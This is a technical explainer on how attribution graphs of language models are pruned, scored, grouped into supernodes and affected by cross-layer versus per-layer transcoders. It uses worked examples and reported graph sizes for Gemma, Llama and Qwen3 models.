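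A fixed cut-off may be stricter in some layers than in others, even within one model. Shabalin and Piotrowski select the strongest neurons by keeping a fixed number in each layer instead of applying one activation threshold throughout. In Qwen3, the threshold this implies rises by about a factor of ten from the early layers to the late ones. Edge weights are proportional to the source's activation, so a fixed cut-off on them could also be uneven across layers, unless the normalisation denominators compensate.

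Limits on the number of nodes can completely hide edge growth. Hanna and Ameisen include only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes in a Qwen3 graph, partly because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. The table of edge weights grows with the square of the number of nodes, while the number of backward passes grows in proportion to it. If the L0 values measured two-thirds of the way through the Qwen3 models hold at every layer, a ten-token prompt produces about 5,300 feature nodes in the 1.7B model and 12,600, 15,800 and 22,400 in the three larger ones. The cap would cut all three larger graphs to 7,500 feature nodes. For the 14B model, this would reduce the possible edges from about 135 million to 15 million, assuming the remaining features were spread evenly. Shabalin and Piotrowski set a much higher cap of 100,000 feature nodes and used prompts of 8 to 20 tokens. On the same assumption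 about L0, even a 20-token prompt on the 14B model would stay below this cap, with about 45,000 feature nodes and over 500 million possible edges.

The square relationship also applies when analysts remove nodes. The default pruning used by Ameisen and colleagues typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Removing nine-tenths of the nodes would by itself cut the possible edges about 100-fold, so the other factor of about five comes from removing weak edges between the nodes that remain.

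## How pruning works and how much of the graph it keeps

The default pruning method ranks nodes by influence, which is a node's total effect on the output along every path through the graph. Influence includes indirect paths because many features act mainly through other features, and the weight of a node's direct edge to the output would miss those effects. The algorithm removes the nodes with the least influence, then the least important edges between the remaining nodes.

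### How influence is calculated

The calculation starts from a table of edge weights with a row for each target and a column for each source. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every weight and divide each row by its sum, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. Each entry $A_{ts}$ of the resulting matrix $A$ is the share of target $t$'s input that comes from source $s$. For example, a feature with two incoming edges of weight 3 and −1 gets shares of 0.75 and 0.25.

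$A$ covers paths of a single edge. Multiplying it by itself gives the paths of two edges, because each entry of $A^2$ multiplies the shares along a two-step path and adds up the results over all the nodes in between. $A^3$ does the same for three edges, and so on. Adding the powers together gives the influence matrix:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because edges only run forwards through the model, so no path can form a loop. The expression on the right gives the same answer with one matrix inversion. A node's influence is its entry in the output's row of $B$. If the graph has several output nodes, the algorithm averages their rows, weighted by the probability of each token.

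A node's influence can also be read as the probability that a random walk backwards from the output passes through it. The walk moves one edge at a time, choosing each source with a probability equal to its share of the current node's input. It stops when it reaches an input token or an error node, since neither has incoming edges.

Taking absolute values discards the direction of each effect. A feature that suppresses the output ranks as high as one that promotes it equally strongly, and two large inputs that cancel out both count in full. The ranking still agrees fairly well with experiments. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output changed. Influence predicted the size of the change better than the feature's direct edge to the output, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. For effects of one feature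 on another, the rank correlation between influence and the measured change was 0.72.

### A worked example

A made-up example graph has one output, two features (a and b), two input tokens and one error node. The output takes 0.6 of its input from a, 0.25 from b and 0.15 from the error node. Feature a takes 0.4 from b and 0.6 from token 1. Feature b takes 0.2 from token 1 and 0.8 from token 2.

Feature a has an influence of 0.6 because its only path to the output is its direct edge. For feature b, the direct edge contributes 0.25 and the path through feature a contributes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so its influence is 0.49. The same calculation gives the influence of each token.

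| Node | Calculation | Influence | Cumulative share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.6 | 0.600 | 29% |
| b | 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.490 | 52% |
| Token 1 | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.49 × 0.2 | 0.458 | 74% |
| Token 2 | 0.49 × 0.8 | 0.392 | 93% |
| Error node | 0.15 | 0.150 | 100% |

The influences add up to 2.09, not 1, because an effect that passes through several nodes counts once at each of them. This total is also the average number of steps the backward walk takes before it stops.

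The algorithm sorts the nodes by influence and keeps them while their cumulative share is at most 80%, the default threshold. Here it keeps a, b and token 1. Token 2 would take the total to 93%, so the algorithm drops it and the error node.

Applied literally, the rule would also delete the output node, which has no influence on itself, so software has to exempt some nodes. The circuit-tracer library always keeps the output and token nodes, so it would keep token 2. Other implementations exempt the error nodes. Some also keep the node that crosses the 80% threshold, which here is token 2. Keeping that one extra node makes a negligible difference in a graph with hundreds of nodes, but the exemptions can matter because a long prompt has many tokens and a deep model has many error nodes.

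The second step removes edges. The algorithm rescales the remaining inputs so that they again add up to 1 for each node, then recalculates influence. It scores each edge by multiplying the source's share of the target's input by the target's influence. If the target is an output, the algorithm uses the output's probability as its influence. It keeps the highest-scoring edges that together account for 98% of the total score.

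Dropping nodes removes two of the example's seven edges. The weakest of the remaining five, from b to a, has 12% of the total score, so the 98% rule keeps all five. In a real graph, most edges have tiny scores, and the same rule removes many of the weakest. After token 2 is dropped, rescaling also makes token 1 appear to supply all of b's input, although it originally supplied a fifth.

Ameisen and colleagues describe their pruning thresholds of 80% and 98% as arbitrary. They chose the values by hand, looking for graphs that were small enough to read but still contained the important paths.

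### The replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph explains. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than to error nodes. In the example, the tokens have a combined influence of 0.458 + 0.392 = 0.85 and the error node has 0.15, so the score is 0.85. The score is also the chance that the backward walk ends at a token.

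The completeness score looks at every node's inputs instead of at whole paths. It is the share of those inputs that comes from something other than error nodes, with each receiving node weighted by its influence. In the example, the output (weight 1) gets 0.85 of its input from non-error nodes, while a (weight 0.6) and b (weight 0.49) get all of theirs:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.85 + 0.6 \times 1 + 0.49 \times 1}{1 + 0.6 + 0.49} = \frac{1.94}{2.09} \approx 0.93$$

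Completeness is the share of steps in the walk that don't land on an error node. It is more lenient than the replacement score because a path that runs through three features and then ends in an error node still gets credit for the three features, whereas the replacement score gives it none.

To measure the effect of pruning, Ameisen and colleagues recalculate both scores with the removed nodes counted as errors. If the algorithm drops token 2 from the example, the replacement score falls from 0.85 to 0.46 and completeness falls from 0.93 to 0.74. The replacement score falls so far because the algorithm removed an input token, which circuit-tracer would exempt from pruning.

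### How much smaller the graphs become

Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes 10-fold and the number of edges 500-fold, while reducing completeness by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues note that the exact reductions depend on prompt length. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Removing nodes cuts the number of edges about 100-fold, because an edge remains only if the nodes at both ends do. The 98% rule cuts the number by another factor of about five.

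These figures are roughly consistent with one another. If a pruned graph has 10,000 edges after a 500-fold reduction, the raw graph would have about 5 million. The number of possible edges is roughly a quarter of the square of the number of feature nodes, so the raw graph would have about 4,500 feature nodes. That corresponds to a prompt of about 19 tokens on Haiku or 51 on the 18-layer model, at their average L0 values. Pruning would leave about 450 nodes, averaging 22 incoming edges each. All of these figures are derived, but they help explain why a pruned graph is still hard to read.

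The threshold strongly affects the result. Ameisen and colleagues used four thresholds to prune the graph for a second acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", whose correct completion is "SG".

| Node threshold | Nodes after pruning (measured) | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

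Adding nodes brings quickly diminishing gains in completeness. The first 27 nodes give a completeness of 0.58, the next 28 add 0.12, and the 99 nodes between the two strictest explanations in the table add only 0.04. Completeness is below the threshold in every row, as expected, because error nodes left after pruning count towards the threshold but not towards completeness.

The default graph has far fewer nodes than the hundreds that Ameisen and colleagues describe as common. The prompt has only about eight tokens, so the averages for the 18-layer model imply a raw graph of about 850 nodes. On that estimate, pruning kept about one node in fifteen.

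The pruning threshold matters as much as the choice of model when comparing node counts across models. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 gives 4.3 times as many nodes on this prompt, a larger difference than the 2.7-fold gap in L0 between Haiku and the 18-layer model. Pruned counts are comparable only between graphs made with the same thresholds, the same exemptions and the same node cap, if one was applied before pruning.

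### Whether larger models keep a smaller share

If pruning kept a tenth of the nodes in every model, pruned graphs would grow by the same factor as raw ones. No one appears to have published what share of nodes pruning keeps in models of different sizes. Ameisen and colleagues describe a 10-fold reduction in nodes as typical, but don't give separate figures for Haiku and the 18-layer model.

The share of nodes that pruning keeps depends on how evenly influence is spread over them. The table shows the results of the 80% rule for three made-up distributions, each in graphs of 1,000 and 10,000 nodes.

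| How influence is distributed | Nodes kept out of 1,000 | Nodes kept out of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal for all nodes | 800 | 8,000 |
| Proportional to 1/rank (the tenth node has a tenth of the first one's influence) | About 220 | About 1,410 |
| Falls by 1% from each node to the next | 160 | 160 |

In the first case, the pruned graph grows tenfold, as the raw graph does. In the second it grows about sixfold, and in the third it doesn't grow at all, because the extra nodes have almost no influence. A larger model could therefore have many more active features than a small one and still produce a pruned graph of similar size. Its pruned graph could also be larger, if influence were more evenly spread in the larger model.

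Researchers have measured a case in image generators where a smaller raw graph left a larger pruned one. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built attribution graphs for FLUX.1[schnell], which generates images from written prompts. The layers they studied process text and image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. The researchers trained a transcoder, similar to a PLT, for each layer and stream. Each graph traces the causes of one feature instead of the final output. They measured 86 graphs, 51 for features in the image stream and 35 for features in the text stream.

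| Median counts (measured) | Image-stream targets | Text-stream targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nodes, raw | 10,356 | 4,092 |
| Nodes, after merging positions | 900 | 1,010 |
| Nodes, pruned | 310 | 493 |
| Edges, raw | 1,442,714 | 1,302,581 |
| Edges, after merging positions | 272,805 | 421,750 |
| Edges, pruned | 16,297 | 61,240 |

Before pruning, the graphs for text features have fewer than half as many nodes as those for image features. After pruning, they have about 60% more nodes and nearly four times as many edges. Mazur and colleagues explain that a few features have most of the influence in the image stream, while influence is spread more evenly in the text stream, so pruning has to keep more features there to meet the 80% rule.

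Part of the reversal happens before pruning, though, when the researchers merge all the copies of a feature at different positions into one node and do the same for error and input nodes. An image has 1,024 positions in this model, so merging shrinks the image graphs far more and leaves them slightly smaller than the text graphs. Pruning then widens the gap, keeping 34% of the merged nodes for image features and 49% for text features. If it had kept 34% in both cases, the text graphs would have had about 350 nodes instead of 493.

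Mazur and colleagues apply the same 80% and 98% thresholds as Ameisen and colleagues, but separately to each stream, so that one stream can't crowd out the other. They also exempt error nodes. Their pruning step cuts nodes only about 2.4-fold and edges about 10-fold, largely because merging has already shrunk the graph. The pruned edges into the target feature accounted for about 5% of the quantity the graph was meant to explain.

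The size of these graphs also depends on how far the researchers explored before pruning. Mazur and colleagues normally stop after 1,000 backward passes. In a test on 30 target features, tripling the limit from 500 to 1,500 roughly doubled the average pruned graph, from 317 to 652 nodes. The larger graphs were only slightly more accurate, as the rank correlation between their predictions and the effects of switching features off rose from 0.66 to 0.69.

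### Choosing a fixed number of features

Another approach is to decide in advance how many features to keep. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) do this in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, using publicly available CLTs for Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) and Gemma-2-2B (26 layers). They keep between 50 and 800 features per prompt, counting a feature once for each token position where it is active.

Their scoring method compares two runs of the model, one on the original prompt and one on a corrupted version that should lead to a different answer. For each feature, it estimates how much the change in activation between the runs affects the answer. Because a CLT feature writes to many layers, the score adds up its estimated effects at all of them. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every active feature. The score is higher for features that distinguish the right answer from a particular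 wrong one, whereas influence ranks features by their role in producing the output in general.

One of Chen and colleagues' tasks uses prompts such as "Then, Arthur and Ruby had a long argument, and afterwards Ruby said to", where the right answer is "Arthur". These prompts activate an average of 4,188 features in Llama and 5,190 in Gemma. The researchers ran each model with only the selected features and measured faithfulness, the share of the full model's preference for the right name that the reduced model recovers. A score of 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the full model.

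| Features kept per prompt | Faithfulness, Llama-3.2-1B | Faithfulness, Gemma-2-2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 800 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

A set of features small enough to read by hand recovers about a third of the behaviour, and recovering most of it takes several hundred features. Recovering behaviour is a harder test than completeness, which measures how much of the attribution within the graph the kept nodes account for.

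Gemma is the larger and deeper model and has 24% more active features, yet the same number of features recovers more of its behaviour at every budget. This suggests that the number of features that matter for a task needn't grow in proportion to the number active. But the evidence is weak because the models come from different families, their CLTs have dictionaries of different shapes, and Gemma's scores varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations of 0.38 to 0.52.

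Chen and colleagues found a similar result when they patched active features one at a time. On average, only about 255 features in Llama and 185 in Gemma had any measurable effect. They attribute this to redundancy, with other features compensating for the one that changed. Judging features in isolation is therefore risky, because two features that back each other up can each look useless.

Chen and colleagues added a second stage to account for such interactions. It tests whether a feature near the cut-off has more effect together with features already selected than their separate effects would suggest. In Llama, this stage kept a feature that responds to tokens beginning with J, which strengthens the effect of a later feature for given names. With the extra stage, 50 features reproduced the model's output about as well as 75 did without it. The advantage shrank as the number of selected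 features grew and had disappeared by 200.

Small budgets can also remove parts of the mechanism that a reader would want to see. For example, one feature responds to the "and" that joins two names, as in "Arthur and Ruby". Pruning kept this feature at a budget of 100 but removed it at 50.

Chen and colleagues also report that 100 well-chosen features match the original output about as closely as 4,000 chosen at random from the active ones, and conclude that the vast majority of active features are causally irrelevant. The comparison is less striking than it sounds, because 4,000 features are about 95% of the active set in Llama. A random selection of that size includes nearly every active feature, yet it does no better than the best 100, which recover only a third of the model's preference. Deleting even a small share of the features at random seems to do a lot of damage. The faithfulness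 figures are a better guide to how many features a useful explanation needs.

Chen and colleagues spend about 2.35 cents per feature to have language models write and test a description. Describing every active feature on one prompt would cost $98 for Llama and $122 for Gemma, while describing 100 features would cost at most $2.35.

### Grouping nodes into supernodes

Even a well-pruned graph usually contains many features that do almost the same job, so the last stage of reading a graph is to combine them into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on what they want to explain. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction. A feature with several unrelated meanings can still belong to a group if one of those meanings is relevant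 to the prompt.

The researchers then calculate new edges between the groups. For a source group $S$ and a target group $T$, the weight is

$$w_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} f_t \sum_{s \in S} A_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} f_t}$$

where $A_{ts}$ is again a share of input and $f_t$ is the fraction of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. This is an average of how much each member of $T$ receives from $S$, with more weight on the members that bring in information from elsewhere. Suppose a group has two features that get 0.3 and 0.1 of their input from $S$, and 0.8 and 0.4 of their input from outside the group. The edge from $S$ has a weight of (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1) / 1.2, or about 0.23.

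A supernode diagram explains less than the pruned graph it came from. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that detect that a prompt is a maths problem, so they don't score their diagrams for completeness.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, automated the grouping of features into supernodes for Gemma-2-2B, using a public CLT. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short test prompts about them. The software records where each feature is most active on these prompts and uses fixed rules to assign it a role. For example, a feature that always peaks on "Texas" is a detector for that word, while one that peaks on the words just before "Austin" probably promotes "Austin" as the next word. Features with the same role and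 name form a supernode.

For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had 1,182 features after filtering by influence. The software placed 458 of them in eight supernodes. A person had already grouped the graph for the same prompt by hand, so the two groupings can be compared directly.

| Dallas prompt, Gemma-2-2B, CLT | Automated grouping | Grouping by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
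| Features included | 458 | 21 |
| Supernodes | 8 | 5 |
| Completeness | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Replacement score | 0.53 | 0.30 |

Both scores count features outside the groups as errors. The automated version explains more but uses 22 times as many features. The person who made the smaller version kept only a few features that convey the main idea.

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to change the model's answer. Starting from prompts about cities in the 49 other states, they suppressed the features for the original state and boosted those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The model switched to Austin in 40 of 49 cases with the automated groups for the Dallas features and in 38 with the human ones. Random features never worked, and boosting the features with the most influence, regardless of meaning, worked in only six cases even with about 100 features. Influence is therefore useful for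 deciding which features to look at, but it doesn't show which ones represent a particular concept.

The same procedure gave mixed results on other subjects. The best combination of groups redirected the answer 73% of the time across all pairs of states, 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names.

Birardi and Paulo estimate that an experienced person takes about two hours to read one graph. Their software takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single graphics card, including generating the graph, but a researcher still has to check the labels and work out how the groups interact. In the Dallas graph, 724 features remain outside any group, and nearly half of the influence flowing from the input tokens to the output bypasses the grouped features. Birardi and Paulo tested only one model, on short factual prompts in English, so their results don't show whether a larger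 model would need more supernodes or just more features in each.

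## How cross-layer features shorten the paths through deep models

Many near-identical features in a graph are copies of one another in successive layers. A model often has to rewrite the same information in layer after layer, and a PLT graph shows each rewrite as a new node. A single CLT feature can replace the whole series. The type of transcoder therefore affects how many steps lie between the prompt and the output, and possibly how that number changes as models get deeper.

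### Why models rewrite the same information

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the resulting vector tends to get longer. If $x$ is the residual stream and $f$ is what a layer adds, the square of the new length, or norm, is

$$\|x+f\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|f\|^2 + 2\,x \cdot f$$

The norm grows unless $f$ points against $x$ strongly enough for the last term to outweigh the one before it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that addition alone favours growth. In that paper's experiments, norms in standard models were up to 120 times those in its alternative design. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that norms often grow by several orders of magnitude between the input embeddings and the final layers. Ameisen and colleagues also observed this growth in their 18-layer model.

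Gemma 3 normalises each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, but Qwen3 does not. Shabalin and Piotrowski say this is why neuron activations in Qwen3 are so much larger in late layers than in early ones.

As the residual stream grows, a vector that an early layer wrote counts for less and less, because each layer divides the stream by a number that increases with the stream's norm. Ameisen and colleagues discuss a conjecture that this is useful to the model, because a layer can reduce the influence of old information without erasing it, by writing new information at a larger scale. The model then has to amplify any old information that later layers still use.

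Suppose the norm grows by 5% per layer, so that an early vector loses half its weight in about 14 layers. If the model rewrites the vector each time its weight halves, an 18-layer model does so once and an 80-layer model does so five times. In this made-up example, the number of rewrites depends on the total growth of the norm, so a deeper model needs more of them only if its norm grows more overall.

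### Measuring path length

Ameisen and colleagues measure path length with the matrix $A$ of input shares that they also use to calculate influence. Stopping the sum of its powers at $\ell$ gives the influence that reaches the output from the input tokens in at most $\ell$ edges:

$$P_\ell = \sum_{e} \left( \sum_{i=0}^{\ell} A^i \right)_{t,e}$$

Here $t$ is the output node and $e$ runs over the input tokens. Without a limit on length, the sum equals the replacement score, $R$. The average path length weights each length by its share of the tokens' influence:

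$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{\ell} \ell\,(P_\ell - P_{\ell-1})$$

In a made-up example, a PLT graph has three Copenhagen features in successive layers. Of the output's input, 0.8 comes from the third feature and 0.2 from the first. All of the third feature's input comes from the second, whose own input is 0.75 from the first and 0.25 from an error node. All of the first feature's input comes from the token. The four-edge path through all three features has a strength of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the two-edge path through only the first has a strength of 0.2. The replacement score is therefore 0.8, and the average path length is (4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 3.5. If one CLT feature replaced all three, the only path would have two edges.

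The table compares real graphs for the 18-layer model on two prompts, built using a CLT and PLTs with 10 million features each. One prompt is an analogy about capital cities. The other is "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone".

| 18-layer model | CLT | PLTs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average path length, capitals prompt (measured) | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score, telephone prompt (measured) | 0.80 | 0.78 |
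| Replacement score, telephone prompt (measured) | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average steps in a backward walk, telephone prompt (derived) | About 2.0 | About 2.9 |

A path of 2.3 edges passes through 1.3 features on average, and a path of 3.7 edges, the average in the PLT graph, passes through 2.7. A reader of the PLT graph therefore has to interpret about twice as many features along a typical path. Both average lengths are far below the maximum of 18 edges, which a path reaches only if it passes through a feature in each of the 17 MLP layers.

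Longer paths also lower the replacement score, as the telephone prompt shows. Its two graphs have almost the same completeness, so a single step is about equally likely to land on an error node in both, but a longer path has more steps at which this can happen. The last row of the table is calculated by dividing one minus the replacement score by one minus completeness. It includes walks that end in error nodes, so it isn't directly comparable with the first row.

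Amplification accounts for some of the longer paths. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven in the PLT graph that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced these to features in layer 1. This removes edges as well as nodes, because seven features in seven different layers can have up to 21 edges among themselves, while features in the same layer can have none.

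### What deeper models might change

If deeper models amplify information over more layers, paths should get longer with depth in PLT graphs but not necessarily in CLT graphs. This is an inference, because no one appears to have published path lengths for transcoder graphs from models of different depths.

The closest measurement, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), covers five Pythia models. The average shortest path through their circuits rises from 1.71 edges in the 70-million-parameter model to 2.22 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The increase doesn't follow depth closely, since the 410-million-parameter model has more layers than the 1-billion-parameter model (24 versus 16) but a shorter average path (2.02 versus 2.12). These circuits consist of whole model components instead of features, and the measurement ignores edge direction, so it can't show whether amplification chains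 get longer.

Comparisons between models of different depths should use the same type of transcoder. Switching from a CLT to PLTs made the average path in the 18-layer model 60% longer. Comparing a shallow model's CLT graph with a deep model's PLT graph could therefore show longer paths even if depth had no effect.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) take a lot of compute to train on deep models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU, while one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take 3,844 hours. Google DeepMind trained CLTs for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

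### Whether the short paths are real

A CLT has a different causal structure from the model it imitates, so a short path may leave out steps that the model takes. Ameisen and colleagues raise this problem. In their PLT graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the CLT graph is wrong about the mechanism.

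They reply that collapsed chains are easier to read and less likely to break. In a PLT chain, a single missing feature can stop the reader from tracing the path further back.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tests the objection on a tiny model whose mechanism is known because the researchers set its weights by hand. The model takes four binary inputs and checks whether the first two differ and the last two differ. Four neurons in the first layer detect differences within the two pairs, and one neuron in the second layer combines their results.

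The researchers then trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table, including one for each of the four inputs where the answer is true. A graph built on this CLT would show the inputs leading straight to the answer, although the model needs an intermediate step. PLTs trained on the same data recovered both steps.

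The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors grows more slowly than the number of layers it writes to. The combined length is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths, so a feature that writes vectors of equal length to nine layers has a combined length only three times that of one vector. Nine separate features would be penalised nine times. A top-k CLT doesn't penalise extra decoder vectors. The advantage of using one feature is the same whether the later layers repeat old information or compute something new, so training doesn't distinguish amplification from a real sequence of steps.

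The evidence from language models is less clear. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while PLTs trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. When they compared graphs for Gemma-2-2B on dozens of prompts, nearly all the contribution to the top output came from the first two layers with CLTs, but it built up fairly evenly across layers with PLTs. Different groups had trained those two sets of transcoders, which could explain some of the difference. Not all CLTs concentrate their features at the start, either. The one that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B-Base used the most features in the middle layers.

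In one case, the two designs led to different explanations of the same behaviour. Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the PLT graph, features for selling combine with features for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggests that the model uses general grammar plus some memorisation. The CLT graph has no such verb features and links the output mainly to features for individual tokens in the first two layers, which suggests pure memorisation.

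The verb features seem to reflect something in the model. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. This is good evidence that the CLT missed a feature, but weaker evidence that CLTs miss such features systematically. The researchers acknowledge that the PLT graph could be the misleading one, because the true mechanism is unknown.

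PLTs can be unfaithful too, so a longer path is not necessarily more accurate. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread constructs examples in which transcoders use a different mechanism from the model, starting with a one-layer model that calculates absolute values.

Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly by making the same change inside the original model and the local replacement model, then comparing the effects in later layers. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions, and agreement fell over further layers. PLTs gave broadly similar results, so neither design is clearly more faithful on this test. The PLTs' errors were smaller after one layer but grew slightly faster after several.

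One proposed remedy is to let each CLT feature write only to nearby layers. With a limit of five layers, an 80-layer model would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240. But this could make path length depend on depth again, because writing the same information to all 80 layers would take at least 16 successive features. Another proposal is to penalise each decoder vector separately. A reader of the researchers' online write-up tried this on Qwen3 and reported little change in how active features were spread over the layers.

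### Comparisons on open models

In a 2025 review on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and attribution graphs, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations compared CLTs and PLTs on open models. They trained both on GPT-2 small, giving the PLTs four times as many features so that the parameter counts roughly matched. The CLTs generally had higher replacement scores at the same L0 on a set of 260 prompts, and they also did better on Llama 3.2 1B. The review describes the PLTs as "not dramatically worse". The CLTs' advantage fits the idea that shorter paths accumulate fewer errors, but the review doesn't report path lengths. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two designs performed very similarly when they replaced the MLPs in a vision model.

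Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also tried to get the benefit of a CLT with less compute by adding a linear connection from each MLP's input to its output in a PLT. This lets information from earlier features pass through without new features. If amplification were just linear copying, the connection should capture much of the CLT's advantage. In GPT-2 small, it reduced the reconstruction error but didn't improve the replacement score. In Llama, it helped somewhat, but less than a CLT did. It is still unclear why cross-layer connections help.

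Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares a CLT with neurons rather than with PLTs. Goodfire trained the CLT on GPT-2 small, with an L0 of 79, and gave the model the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Researchers had already identified neurons that favour end years later than the start year, whatever the start year is. Several CLT features also promote later years, but some are much more specialised. One affects the output only when the last two digits of the start year are between 06 and 14.

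The CLT's most influential features for comparing years are often in later layers, and the one with the strongest direct effect on the answer "18" is in layer 8 of a 12-layer model. So the CLT didn't move all of this computation to the first layers.

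## Graph sizes reported for Gemma, Llama and Qwen3 models

Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen3 models have public weights, so anyone with a suitable graphics card can build attribution graphs for them. According to Hanna and colleagues, the circuit-tracer library handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source tools stopped at 2 billion. Researchers have since built thousands of graphs for these models, but they rarely report how many nodes each graph has.

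The largest collection of graphs is for Gemma-2-2B. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built about 10,400 graphs for this model and repeated the work on Llama-3.2-1B. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a graph for each line of code that Gemma-2-2B wrote, to test whether the graph's shape could predict mistakes.

The table combines these two studies with others from earlier sections. The counts are measured averages or single measurements unless marked as derived, and empty cells indicate missing figures.

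| Model (layers) | Transcoders | Prompt tokens | Node cap | Raw feature nodes | Pruned nodes | Edges | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B (26) | CLT | About 16 | | 5,190 | | | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-2B (26) | CLT | About 9 | | | 1,182 (features only) | | Birardi and Paulo |
| Gemma-2-2B (26) | CLT | Up to 60 | | | 487 to 734 (derived) | | Palit and colleagues |
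| Gemma-2-2B (26) | PLT | | 8,192 | | | | He and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B (16) | CLT | About 16 | | 4,188 | | | Chen and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B (16) | CLT | Up to 60 | | | 371 to 578 (derived) | | Palit and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-9B (42) | | | | | | | |
| Gemma 3 4B (34) | PLT | Text and images | 7,500 | | | | *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* |
| Gemma 3 1B to 27B (26 to 62) | PLT, L0 of 41 to 47 per layer | 8 to 20 | 100,000 | | | | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
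| Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 14B (28 to 40) | PLT | 8 to 20 | 100,000 | | | | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
| Qwen3 0.6B to 14B (28 to 40) | PLT, L0 of 19 to 56 per layer | About 19 | 7,500 | | | | Hanna and Ameisen |

The edges column is empty, so any figure for edge growth in these models has to be calculated. Even the node counts are hard to compare. Birardi and Paulo's graph of a nine-token prompt has more nodes than the average graph from Palit and colleagues, whose prompts could be several times as long. The two groups probably filtered their graphs differently or used different CLTs.

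### Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B

Hanna and colleagues list a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and two cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) of different sizes for Gemma-2-2B, and a set of PLTs and one CLT for Llama-3.2-1B. They publish one Gemma graph made with a CLT, for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and one made with the PLTs, for a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan's sport. The prompts differ and the paper gives no node counts, so these two graphs don't show how the type of transcoder affects graph size.

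Chen and colleagues provide the best comparison of raw graphs, having run Gemma and Llama on the same kind of prompt. Gemma had 24% more active features than Llama but has 63% more layers, so it averaged fewer active features per layer, at about 200 per prompt compared with Llama's 262.

Palit and colleagues provide the best comparison for pruned graphs. They study linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept, such as whether a text is toxic, from the residual stream at one layer. For each prompt, they built an output graph that traces the model's next token and a probe graph that traces the probe's score. They pruned the graphs to 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence, and reported roughly how many nodes appeared only in the output graph, only in the probe graph, and in both. Adding the number of shared nodes to the number found only in one graph gives that graph's approximate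 size.

| Pruned nodes (derived) | Output graph, Gemma | Output graph, Llama | Ratio | Probe graph, Gemma | Probe graph, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | 513 | 372 | 1.38 | 356 (layer 22) | 413 (layer 14) |
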